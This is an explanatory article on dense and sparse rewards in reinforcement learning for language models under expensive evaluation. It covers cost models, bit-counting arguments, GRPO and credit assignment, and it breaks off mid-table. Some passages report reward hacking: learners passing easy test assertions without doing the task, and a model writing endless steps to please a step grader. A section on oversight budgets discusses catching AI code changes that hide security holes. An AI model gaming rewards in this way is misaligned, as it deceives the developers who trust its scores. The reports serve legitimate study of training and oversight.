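# Dense and sparse rewards in reinforcement learning when each evaluation is expensive

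## What makes an evaluation expensive, and what "dense" means

In reinforcement learning, a machine attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that behaviour like the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The method has long been used in games and robotics. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, AI companies have also applied it on a large scale to language models, at first mostly on mathematics and programming problems where a program can check the answer.

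Checking an answer of that kind takes almost no time or computation, and much of the research assumes this. Many other tasks take far longer to score. An expert may need an hour to judge a research plan, an agent that writes machine-learning code gets its score only after the code has trained a model, and a laboratory experiment can take weeks. In these cases a developer can produce attempts far faster than anyone can score them, so the important measure is how much the learner improves per score.

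In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing its next action from what has happened so far. In a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the policy is the model itself. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the last. The *evaluator* is whatever judges the work, which may be a person, a test suite, an experiment, a simulator or a stronger model. An *evaluation* is one call to the evaluator, and the *reward* is the number taken from it for training. A *sparse* reward comes once per trajectory, usually at the end, while a *dense* reward comes at many points along the way.

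### From a score to an update

Most current training of language models by reinforcement uses a policy gradient. In words: for every token the model produced, nudge the model's parameters so that the token becomes more likely if things went well and less likely if they went badly. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, write the update as

$$u = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \sum_{t} c_{g,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_{g,t} \mid x, w_{g,<t})$$

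Here $x$ is the task, $g$ indexes the trajectories, $t$ indexes the tokens in each trajectory, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term makes token $w_{g,t}$ more likely after the tokens before it. The weight $c_{g,t}$ is that token's credit. Once the trajectories have been generated, the reward enters the formula only through $c$.

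GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a widely used recipe for setting the credit. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, scores each one, and computes

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $R_g$ is the reward of attempt $g$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $A_g$ is the attempt's *advantage*: how much better it did than the average from the same starting point. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, although the evaluator has done eight judgements' worth of work.

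Plain GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, $c$. If a solution sets up a problem correctly but makes an error in its last line, training lowers the probability of the correct lines as well as the wrong one. Dense rewards are meant to fix this by letting $c$ vary within an attempt.

### Three meanings of "efficient"

Papers in this area often report that a method is more sample-efficient, which can refer to at least three ratios. One is improvement per environment step, or action the learner takes. Another is improvement per unit of computation, measured in generated tokens or hours on a graphics processor (GPU). A third is learning per evaluation, which is the improvement in the true objective divided by the number of evaluator calls.

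A method can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for robot arms inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action. It compared a sparse reward from a small image classifier that reports only success or failure with a dense reward from a two-billion-parameter vision-language model that grades progress from 0 to 10. With the dense reward, the policy improved faster per step early in training, but rollouts ran about three times slower. The policy would therefore have had to improve more than about three times faster per step to be ahead in hours. Neither reward required extra trials in the real environment, so the two did not differ on that measure. Both versions ended at similar performance, and the team kept the sparse reward.

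### A cost model

A simple formula keeps the ratios apart:

$$\text{total cost} = N \times (C_{\text{traj}} + k \times C_{\text{eval}})$$

$N$ is the number of trajectories, $C_{\text{traj}}$ is the cost of producing one, $C_{\text{eval}}$ is the cost of one evaluation, and $k$ is the number of evaluator calls per trajectory. An ordinary sparse reward has $k = 1$.

The formula gives a break-even point. At equal total cost, a dense scheme with $k$ calls beats a sparse scheme only if it gets by with fewer trajectories, by a factor of more than

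$$\frac{C_{\text{traj}} + k\,C_{\text{eval}}}{C_{\text{traj}} + C_{\text{eval}}}$$

When evaluation costs almost nothing, this factor is close to 1, and almost any benefit from denser scoring is worth having. The factor approaches $k$ as evaluation comes to account for most of the total cost, so a scheme that scores 150 steps must then produce about 150 times as much learning per trajectory to break even.

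$C_{\text{eval}}$ can be large even when no human is involved. In the baseline system in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a separate language model graded answers against written criteria. Early in training, computing rewards took 254 of the 390 seconds in each step, and the grader occupied 32 GPUs on top of the 32 used for training. Having the model being trained grade its own answers roughly halved the reward time.

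The formula leaves out the cost of building a task and its grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, and several of them put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. This is a fixed cost. A unit test that took a week to write may run in a second, and the developer can run it a million times, whereas an expert has to be paid for each new judgement.

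### Three ways to make a reward dense

The most literal way to make the reward dense is to call the evaluator at every step. This requires an evaluator that can judge unfinished work, which a test suite often can't do, and it makes $k$ equal to the number of steps.

A developer can also get more information from one call, so that $k$ stays at 1. In *T1* (2026), a project to train agents that work at a computer's command line, the reward is the number of test assertions that pass, whereas a plain success-or-failure reward would record only whether all of them did. The same tests run either way. *T1* calls this a dense process reward, but the count summarizes a whole trial, so strictly it is a sparse reward that carries more information. The trained agent's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, but that gain reflects the whole training recipe and does not isolate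 the effect of counting assertions. Partial scores also let a learner cheat in a new way, by passing the easy assertions and leaving the task undone. The project removed tasks whose tests were too weak to verify the task's goal. An expert's written comments also give more information per call, as long as they take little longer than a bare mark.

The remaining way is to produce the extra signals with a model that needs fewer resources to run than the real evaluator. If this model replaces the evaluator on some trajectories, $k$ falls below 1. In the robot experiments of Jiang and colleagues, for example, each method got 2,500 trajectories in the benchmark's own environment. GRPO trained directly on them and raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. Jiang and colleagues used them to fit their video model, trained the policy on imagined attempts, and reached 69.5%. The risk is that success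 in imagination could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged behind, as happened before they updated the video model with data from the improved policy.

People use "dense" for all three, so it is almost impossible to answer in general whether dense rewards save evaluations. Calling the evaluator at every step multiplies the number of evaluations, while using a model that takes little compute can reduce it.

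### Scoring every step of a chip test

A study of chip security shows the difference within one project. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during manufacture. It stays dormant until a few wires that rarely change state ("rare nets") all take their unusual values at once. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to find large sets of rare nets that one input pattern can switch on together, since such patterns are likely to set off a hidden Trojan. The agent builds a set one net at a time, and each new net is checked for compatibility with those already in the set. The reward is the square of the set's new size if the net is compatible, and zero otherwise.

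On a MIPS processor with about 23,500 gates, each check took a few seconds and the agent needed millions of steps. Gohil and colleagues therefore compared a dense reward, calculated at every step, with a sparse reward, calculated once at the end of each episode (their word for a trajectory). Training ran at 0.72 episodes a minute with the dense reward and 63 with the sparse one, about 87 times faster. The best set found had 53 compatible nets with the dense reward and 50 with the sparse one, a loss of 5.6%.

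The cost model fits these figures. The dense scheme covered 108 steps a minute and took 83 seconds per episode, so an episode lasted about 150 steps and $k$ was about 150. With a single check, an episode took just under one second. If the final check took as long as the others, each check took roughly 0.55 seconds of clock time (Gohil and colleagues ran 16 environments in parallel), and everything else in an episode took roughly 0.4 seconds. The sparse scheme made fewer checks per minute than the dense one, 63 against 108, while covering 87 times as many steps.

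Gohil and colleagues next worked out in advance whether each pair of rare nets was compatible. The processor's roughly 1,000 rare nets form about half a million pairs, which they split across 64 processes. The agent could then look up compatibility instead of running the slow check, and skip actions that the table ruled out. Sparse rewards had looked better before this change, but with the table in place, the best of the four combinations they tried gave a reward at every step. The dense signal had been useful all along, but computing each reward with the slow evaluator had taken too long. Doing that work once in advance removed the problem. Few evaluators allow this; an expert's opinions, for example, can't be tabulated in advance.

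### The same reversal in language models

Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in November 2026. They cut each solution to a mathematics problem at five points, sampled four new continuations from each cut, and used the fraction that reached the right answer to estimate the chance of success from that point. Each segment gets credit for the change in that chance between its start and its end. The 20 continuation checks and the check on the original answer give $k = 21$. The checker itself uses almost no compute here, but each extra call needs a continuation to check, and writing the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. In the cost model, the compute for writing them belongs in $C_{\text{eval}}$.

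On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training with the dense reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates. With the same token budget, it completed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for plain GRPO, and finished 14.3 points behind. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. It also did worse per evaluation. With 64 solutions per update, the dense version had used about 67,000 checks when the token budget ran out, compared with about 37,000 for plain GRPO.

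A further study on twelve fresh random seeds varied the number of continuations, and the deficit grew with $k$:

| Continuations per cut | Evaluator calls per trajectory | Points behind plain GRPO, equal tokens | Points behind plain GRPO, equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 21 | 14.9 | 7.8 |

The same team also used earlier results to train a simple regression that predicts, from the language model's internal activations, how likely each partial solution is to succeed. This needs no extra evaluator calls, and the large deficits disappeared, but so did most of the benefit. The better of two versions finished 0.7 points ahead of plain GRPO at equal tokens and 0.7 points behind at equal training time, because fitting the regression also took time.

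The models were small and the problems short, and the size of the deficit depends on the setting. When the solutions could be longer and every method had the same training time, the version with one continuation per cut trailed by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues also note that VinePPO, an earlier method that samples continuations at every reasoning step, outperformed GRPO under a different recipe. The compute spent on sampling does seem to put these methods at a disadvantage, but these results don't show that sampled step scores are never worth computing.

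### Oversight as a budget

The effort needed to judge actions also matters for AI safety. Scalable oversight is the problem of telling whether an AI's action is good even when the AI is very capable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a human could understand, but only with too much work to repeat every time. People often picture actions too subtle for any human to understand instead. For example, a reviewer can establish whether one code change hides a security hole, but doing so for every change would take too much work.

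On this view, a developer has to set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. Better techniques give better oversight for the same money. Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, where a proper check would cost more than the entire project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early systems not far above human ability. He finds it implausible that spending a whole project's budget on checking one of their dangerous actions could fail to expose it, though the budget for a single action easily could.

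He distinguishes two ways oversight can fall short. Throughput is too low when the budget does not cover enough labels (a label is any output of the oversight process, such as a reward or a preference between two actions). Latency is too high when the labels arrive too late. If a hundred reviewers each spend a week on one judgement, the developer gets a hundred labels a week, which may be plenty, but each label is for an attempt by a week-old version of the model. Hiring more reviewers would produce more labels without making them arrive any sooner.

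When labels arrive late, a developer can either stop training and wait or continue and learn from attempts made by an older version of the model. Experiments on asynchronous training show that learning from these older attempts can make training unstable or slow early learning. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, let the copy of the model that generates attempts fall behind the copy that learns. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between synchronizations, so doubling the interval roughly halved that rate. Outside the stable range, lowering the learning rate could delay collapse without preventing it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that an eight-billion-parameter model learned more slowly early in training as the permitted lag grew.

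Corrections can recover much of the loss. In *GAC* (2026), uncorrected GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32, while a method that controls the alignment of gradients stayed stable. At a lag of 16, that method reached 53.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh data. The delays in all these experiments come from generating and queueing text, but a slow judge would create the same mismatch between old attempts and the current model.

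Shlegeris also raises the possibility that training will come to use "many fewer and much more expensive labels" if larger models learn more from each sample in reinforcement learning. $N$ could then fall and $C_{\text{eval}}$ rise within the same budget.

Later evidence partly supports the condition. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on mathematics problems with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same number of samples, but the gain in efficiency flattened beyond 32 billion parameters. With equal computation, the 32-billion model initially outperformed the 72-billion one because a smaller model can complete more training steps. A developer would therefore choose the larger model if judgements were the main expense, but might not if hardware were.

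Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the trade-off between cheap and careful labels in supervised classification rather than reinforcement learning. They priced a careful label at $1 and an unreliable one at $0.10, in an invented currency. With a budget of $64 or less, buying only unreliable labels worked best. From $256 to just under $1,024 a mixture did best, and from $1,024 up only careful labels were worth buying. Model size shifted the balance in the direction Shlegeris suggested. Training on 256 careful labels did not reliably bring out what an eight-billion-parameter model knew about a set of exam questions, but it brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. These models already had the knowledge and needed only to learn the format of the task, so the results probably overstate how well small label sets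 would work for tasks that require new skill.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that a lab would soon spend about $480 of computation on each task in a training run (64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens), or about $2,400 over five uses. They argued that saving money on the task would waste this computation, and predicted that labs would use fewer, better tasks at a few thousand dollars each. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and the prices that Barber and Denain heard some months later were mostly lower. Tan and colleagues provide some independent support for buying fewer tasks. With the total volume of training fixed, they could repeat each problem up to 25 times without a significant loss in performance, though 100 repeats led to overfitting. Repetition spreads the cost of building a task over more attempts,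 but each attempt still needs its own evaluation.

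## How much one final score can tell the learner

If every attempt needs its own evaluation, the amount a learner gets from one evaluation determines how many a developer has to buy. In 2025 several writers tried to put a number on this with information theory, which counts information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Their argument runs as follows:

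1. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit, and less when the result is predictable.
2. A longer trajectory does not raise this limit.
3. The bits a learner receives limit how much it can learn.
4. Richer feedback therefore gets more useful bits out of the same evaluation.

The claims about pass/fail scores and trajectory length are mathematical results, at least for common policy-gradient methods. The claims about learning and richer feedback are partly empirical, and the evidence for them is more mixed.

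### The limit on a pass/fail score

Let $p$ be the pass rate, the probability that the current model succeeds at a given task on one attempt. On average, a pass/fail score then carries

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The formula takes how surprising each result would be and weights it by how often that result occurs. At a pass rate of 1%, a success is very surprising and carries 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each of the other 99 attempts is an expected failure that carries about 0.01 bits, so the average is only 0.08.

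| Pass rate | Average bits per score | Chance that eight attempts all get the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

The formula is symmetric, so a score is as uninformative at a 99% pass rate as at 1%. This matters to a developer who wants to make a competent model highly reliable.

If a task has one correct answer, which the model would give with probability $p$, a demonstration of that answer carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so less likely answers carry more information. At one success in 100,000 attempts, a demonstration carries 16.6 bits, while a score carries about 0.0002 bits on average. A model that starts at this rate must improve tenfold four times to reach a 10% pass rate, and until then each score carries less than half a bit on average. If each tenfold improvement takes similar effort, most of the training happens where scores are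 least informative. This comparison assumes that someone can supply the demonstration. A developer who has to find it by sampling from the model will need about 100,000 attempts, each of which must be evaluated.

### Why a longer attempt carries no more

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a short proof by John Schulman that a longer episode does not increase the information a learner can get from one final score. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, instead. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training even the smallest standard adapter (rank 1) worked as well as training the whole model. The proof suggests that this is because the adapter has little information to store.

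For one trajectory, the simplest policy-gradient update is $u = S \cdot A$. Here $S$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the trajectory more likely, and $A$ is the advantage. $S$ can have billions of entries, but they depend only on the model and on what it wrote. Whatever the update reveals about the evaluator's standards has to come through the single number $A$. If $R$ is the unknown reward function, then

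$$I(u; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left side, the mutual information, measures how much the update reduces uncertainty about $R$, given the training so far. If $A$ can take only two values, the right side is at most one bit, however long the trajectory is.

Thinking Machines trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which produced about 320,000 scores carrying at most one bit each. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about three million parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million trajectories, whose scores carried at most 5.3 million bits.

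These totals are probably too high, because pass rates are rarely 50% and scores for attempts at the same problem carry overlapping information. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and a group of attempts produces $M$ different answers. At most one of the $M$ is correct, so the scores can form only $M+1$ patterns and carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. Eight attempts with eight different answers give at most 3.2 bits. If all eight give the same answer, the last seven checks add no information.

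Schulman notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A learner that also trained to predict the results of its actions, such as the error messages a program will produce, could learn more from each attempt.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same count to compare pretraining with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token supplies at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 later. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass/fail score, so the score supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the figure is less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that reinforcement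 learning supplies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computation than pretraining.

The number of bits per unit of computation matters most to a developer whose main expense is generating trajectories. Per evaluation, a pass/fail score on a million-token attempt can carry as much information as one on a hundred-token attempt, although the learner has a harder time working out which of the million tokens deserve the credit. Pretraining text needs no evaluator, so the amount of information in it does little to help someone decide how to spend an expert's time.

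### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO often fails to use even the few bits it gets. Eight failures in eight attempts are evidence that a task is hard for this model, but GRPO makes no update when all the scores in a group are the same. For a group of $G$ independent attempts with pass rate $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which the last column of the table above shows for groups of eight. To get one group with mixed scores, a developer would need on average about 8 evaluations at a pass rate of 50%, 14 at 10%, and 104 at 1%.

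Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how strongly the other groups push the model. With pass/fail rewards and $k$ successes among $G$ attempts, the average update per attempt is

$$\bar{u} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions that make the successful and failed attempts more likely. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of eight it is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for one success and 0 for none, so most of the difference lies between having one success and having none.

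The same formula gives the group size needed under a simplified model with one parameter per task. At a 50% pass rate, 11 attempts give at least 95% of the average update that a very large group would give. At a 5% pass rate, reaching that level takes 69 attempts, about six times as many evaluations.

Real problem sets contain many tasks at the extremes. Bay and Yearick used a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that came with the success rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts at each. In groups of eight, 44% would be unanimous. Groups of 64 would still leave 17%. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never, and if those rates are exact, no group size helps with them. (Sixty-four attempts can't distinguish a pass rate of zero from a very low one.)

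Logs from actual training look similar or worse. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a standard run with groups of eight in which 58.77% of 16,882 steps produced groups with identical scores. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a share of 85% at the worst point of training.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all get the same score and samples new ones until the batch is full. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 artificial tasks, it raised the pass rate on the hardest tasks faster than the alternatives but had to sample 3.5 times as much. This is a good trade when checking an answer costs almost nothing, but much less attractive when each evaluation is expensive, because the developer has to score a group before knowing whether to discard it.

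### What a fuller score could add

An evaluator who has read a failed solution usually knows more than just that it failed. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the evaluator reports where the first error is. There are eleven possible reports (one for each step, and one for no error), so the report carries at most $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits.

A report of where a ten-step solution first goes wrong, if anywhere, has eleven possible outcomes. It carries the maximum of about 3.5 bits only if all eleven are equally likely, but it can come close when the pass rate is very low. With a 1% pass rate and errors spread evenly over the ten steps, the report carries 3.4 bits on average, about 40 times as much as the pass/fail score. If every error occurs at step three, the location adds nothing to the pass/fail score. The extra bits may also take more evaluation time, since finding the error can be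 slower than comparing a final answer with a key.

A score from 0 to 100 can carry even more information, 6.7 bits if all 101 values are equally likely, but most of this precision is lost if the evaluator would give the same work a different score on another day. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert to grade short stories. When the model graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

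To turn this into bits, assume that the true quality of the learner's outputs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Assume also that the grader's errors are normal, independent of quality, and have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The 10 is an illustration rather than a measurement. The standard formula for a noisy (Gaussian) channel then gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{10^2}{4.5^2}\right) \approx 1.3 \text{ bits}$$

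This is only a little more than the most a pass/fail score can give. If the outputs become more alike, so that their quality varies by only 5 points, the figure falls to 0.6 bits. Grading one output four times and averaging the scores gives 2.2 bits, while grading four different outputs once each gives 5.1 bits in total. A graded score probably helps most at low pass rates, where it can still separate a poor attempt from a slightly better one when neither would pass.

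A graded reward given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Written comments can tell the learner more than a single score can. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that an evaluator has already done the reasoning behind a score, so writing it down takes little extra work. In the lab's system for designing drug molecules, a language model revises candidates in response to written feedback. The system needed on average 3.8 times fewer runs of a docking simulator than a specialized reinforcement learning method. It edits text without changing the model's weights, so the comparison is not between two ways of training the same model.

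The lab also argues that scoring every step would not remove the bottleneck, because the scores would still contain no explanation of what went wrong or how to fix it. This seems a little too strong, since the ten-step example shows that the location of an error alone can give the learner much more information than a final score. But neither a score nor a location shows how to fix the error.

### Bits about the task and bits about everything else

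The strongest objection to the argument from counting bits is that some bits are more valuable than others. A worked solution to a mathematics problem supplies information about every token, including the wording, the layout and the order of the steps, most of which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A pass/fail score supplies at most one bit, but that bit concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve.

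Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) develop and test this idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They accept that $k$ attempts at a problem yield at most $k \cdot H(R)$ bits, where $H(R)$ is the information in one score, but argue that the score lets the learner separate signal from noise. Over many attempts, features that go with success are reinforced, while irrelevant features appear in both successes and failures and cancel out. A learner that copies worked solutions has no way to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so it has to store them all.

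To test this, they trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, to adapt Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. Training with GRPO on school-level word problems raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on solutions reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%. Supervised training could catch up, but it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger.

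The training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem on each pass, which gave about 90,000 scores. Yet the whole change to the model fits in 208 bits. The model must already have had nearly everything it needed to solve the problems, and Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

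This result calls for caution because the experiments cover only mathematics, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models gained much less from such tiny updates. The supervised runs also trained on text the model had not written, which could explain part of the gap.

Still, the experiment weakens the inference that few bits mean little learning. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 behaviours, and if a pretrained model already has a good behaviour that it rarely uses, selecting it can greatly improve performance. A randomly initialized model has no such behaviours to select, and learning a language from scratch, for example, would take far more bits than pass/fail scores could reasonably supply.

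In a small student project at Stanford, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained a pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 100 steps of 16 attempts each. Training on these 1,600 pass/fail scores, which carried at most 1,600 bits of information, raised accuracy on unseen problems from 37.5% to about 52%.

Gernitis also ran the same algorithm with denser rewards. With a step grader, a learned model that scores intermediate steps, accuracy peaked at about 48% and then collapsed to zero, because the model being trained had learned to write more and more steps without ever giving an answer. With a larger teacher model scoring every token, training was stable, but accuracy ended at about 43%. The teacher's signal was much denser, but it measured how closely the student resembled the teacher rather than whether the answer was right.

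The comparison is a clear case in which more bits per trajectory led to less improvement. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) likewise found that making rewards denser can lower the success rate. But the comparison used one small model, 100 test problems and a length limit well below the teacher's usual answer, and other experiments have found large speed-ups from a teacher's token scores, so it does not show that sparse rewards are generally better. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the more general point that data efficiency depends on what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

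Ord concedes much of this, describing his figures as upper bounds and noting that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is not. He guesses that the shortage of bits leads models to improve greatly on the tasks they train on and less on others, but none of the experiments here tests this.

### When no attempt succeeds

A pass/fail score carries no information if the model never passes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. Better task selection does not make such a task learnable because, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out, it can only move effort to other tasks where the model sometimes succeeds.

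Dense rewards do not always help a learner whose final score is always zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped network. They tried plain reinforcement learning, two methods that assign credit to individual steps, and one that encourages varied attempts. On a hard version with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model's success rate stayed at zero with all four methods. On an easier version with three branches of three nodes, where its success rate began at about 20%, the model learned the task with all four.

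The step-level methods failed because their dense rewards came from the same pass/fail check. VinePPO, for instance, calculates each step's credit from sampled continuations. If none succeeds, every step gets zero credit, no matter how many continuations the developer samples.

The other step-level method can use a different model to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helper models that solved the hard puzzle 65% and 85% of the time, and about half or more of the step scores were no longer zero. The learner still failed, and its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters. They think the helpers probably behaved too differently from the learner for the resulting scores to be a useful guide.

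When half the training set consisted of easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, the model went on to solve the hard version with ordinary pass/fail rewards. With two other kinds of easier puzzle, it learned habits that didn't help on the hard one. It learned to check two branches and stop when the networks had only two, and to look up the answer directly when the paths had only two nodes.

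These results come from one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods. But VinePPO failed for a more general reason, which is that any step score calculated only from pass/fail results is zero when every result is a failure. An evaluator who can judge unfinished work directly could still find the first mistake in a solution that was never going to succeed.

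## Credit assignment, and when step rewards provably help

When some attempts succeed and others fail, the learner still has to work out which of its actions made the difference, a problem called *credit assignment*. A final score applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which actions mattered. Scores for individual steps give that information, but how many evaluations they save depends on how the steps combine into a result and how the learner uses its scores.

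### Why a final score gives a noisy gradient

With one final score $R$, the policy-gradient update for the action at step $t$ is

$$\hat{g}_t = R\,s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $h_t$ is everything that came before it, and $s_t$ is the direction that makes the action more likely. Since the same $R$ multiplies every action, good or bad, the difference between them shows up only in the average over many attempts.

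Averaged over the actions the policy might take, $s_t$ is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so making some actions more likely must make others less likely. Any part of $R$ that the action at step $t$ did not influence therefore adds nothing to that action's update on average. In a single attempt, however, that part still multiplies $s_t$ and adds noise. A long attempt contains many other actions, so most of $R$ is noise in the update for any one action.

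The same fact justifies two standard remedies. The learner can subtract a *baseline*, such as the average score, from $R$ without changing the average update. GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline. If the learner has a reward for each step, it can also credit each action with only the rewards that come after it (the *reward-to-go*), because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) corrects his earlier claim that treating each token as a separate action makes the gradient noisier. With a single reward at the end, the reward-to-go at every token equals the final score, so this update is identical to the one that uses the total reward. With a reward at each token, the update that uses the total is noisier, because it credits each token with rewards earned before the model wrote it.

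Length alone can still make the update noisy. The update sums one term per token, and the variance of a sum includes a variance for each term and a covariance for each pair. Fifty tokens give 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, so in the worst case the variance of the update grows with the square of the length, as Jang notes.

### Fifty choices that add up

A small artificial task shows the size of these effects. Suppose an attempt consists of 50 independent yes/no choices, and the learner makes each one by tossing a coin. Write $x_i = +1$ for yes and $x_i = -1$ for no. Each choice contributes $x_i$ to the score, so its effect is 1, plus random noise $e_i$ with variance 1. The final score is

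$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{50} (x_i + e_i)$$

To estimate the effect of choice $i$, the learner multiplies each final score by $x_i$ and averages over attempts. Apart from a constant factor, this is what a policy gradient does for a policy with one parameter per choice. A single attempt gives

$$x_i R = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} x_i x_j + \sum_{j=1}^{50} x_i e_j$$

The 1 is the true effect. The other 49 choices and the 50 noise terms each add a variance of 1, for a total of 99. If the learner had a score for step $i$ alone, it would compute $x_i(x_i + e_i) = 1 + x_i e_i$, which has a variance of 1.

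Averaging over $n$ attempts divides the variance by $n$. To estimate each effect with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs 9,900 attempts if it sees only final scores, or 100 if it sees step scores.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't reduce the variance here, because the average score is already zero. If the evaluator added 100 points to every score, the variance would rise from 99 to 10,099, and subtracting the average would bring it back to 99. Using rewards-to-go reduces the average variance over the 50 choices from 99 to 50. The variance is still 99 for the first choice, since every other choice comes after it, but it falls to 1 for the last. To reduce it to 1 for every choice, the learner also has to know that later rewards don't depend on earlier choices.

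A learner can avoid much of the noise in the naive estimate even with only final scores. Its 50 choices in each attempt are recorded, so each score gives one equation with 50 unknown effects, and least-squares regression estimates all of them together. Once the estimates of the other 49 effects are good, subtracting them leaves only the noise terms and cuts the variance from 99 to about 50. Regression needs more than 100 attempts to be more accurate than the naive estimate.

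Regression helps much more if the noise enters once per evaluation, as when a grader is slightly generous or harsh about the whole attempt. If that noise has a variance of 1, the naive estimate has a variance of 50, and regression cuts it to about 1.

Counting evaluator calls changes the comparison between final scores and step scores:

| Method | Calls per attempt | Variance from one attempt | Calls for a standard error of 0.1 |
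|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, naive estimate | 1 | 99 | 9,900 |
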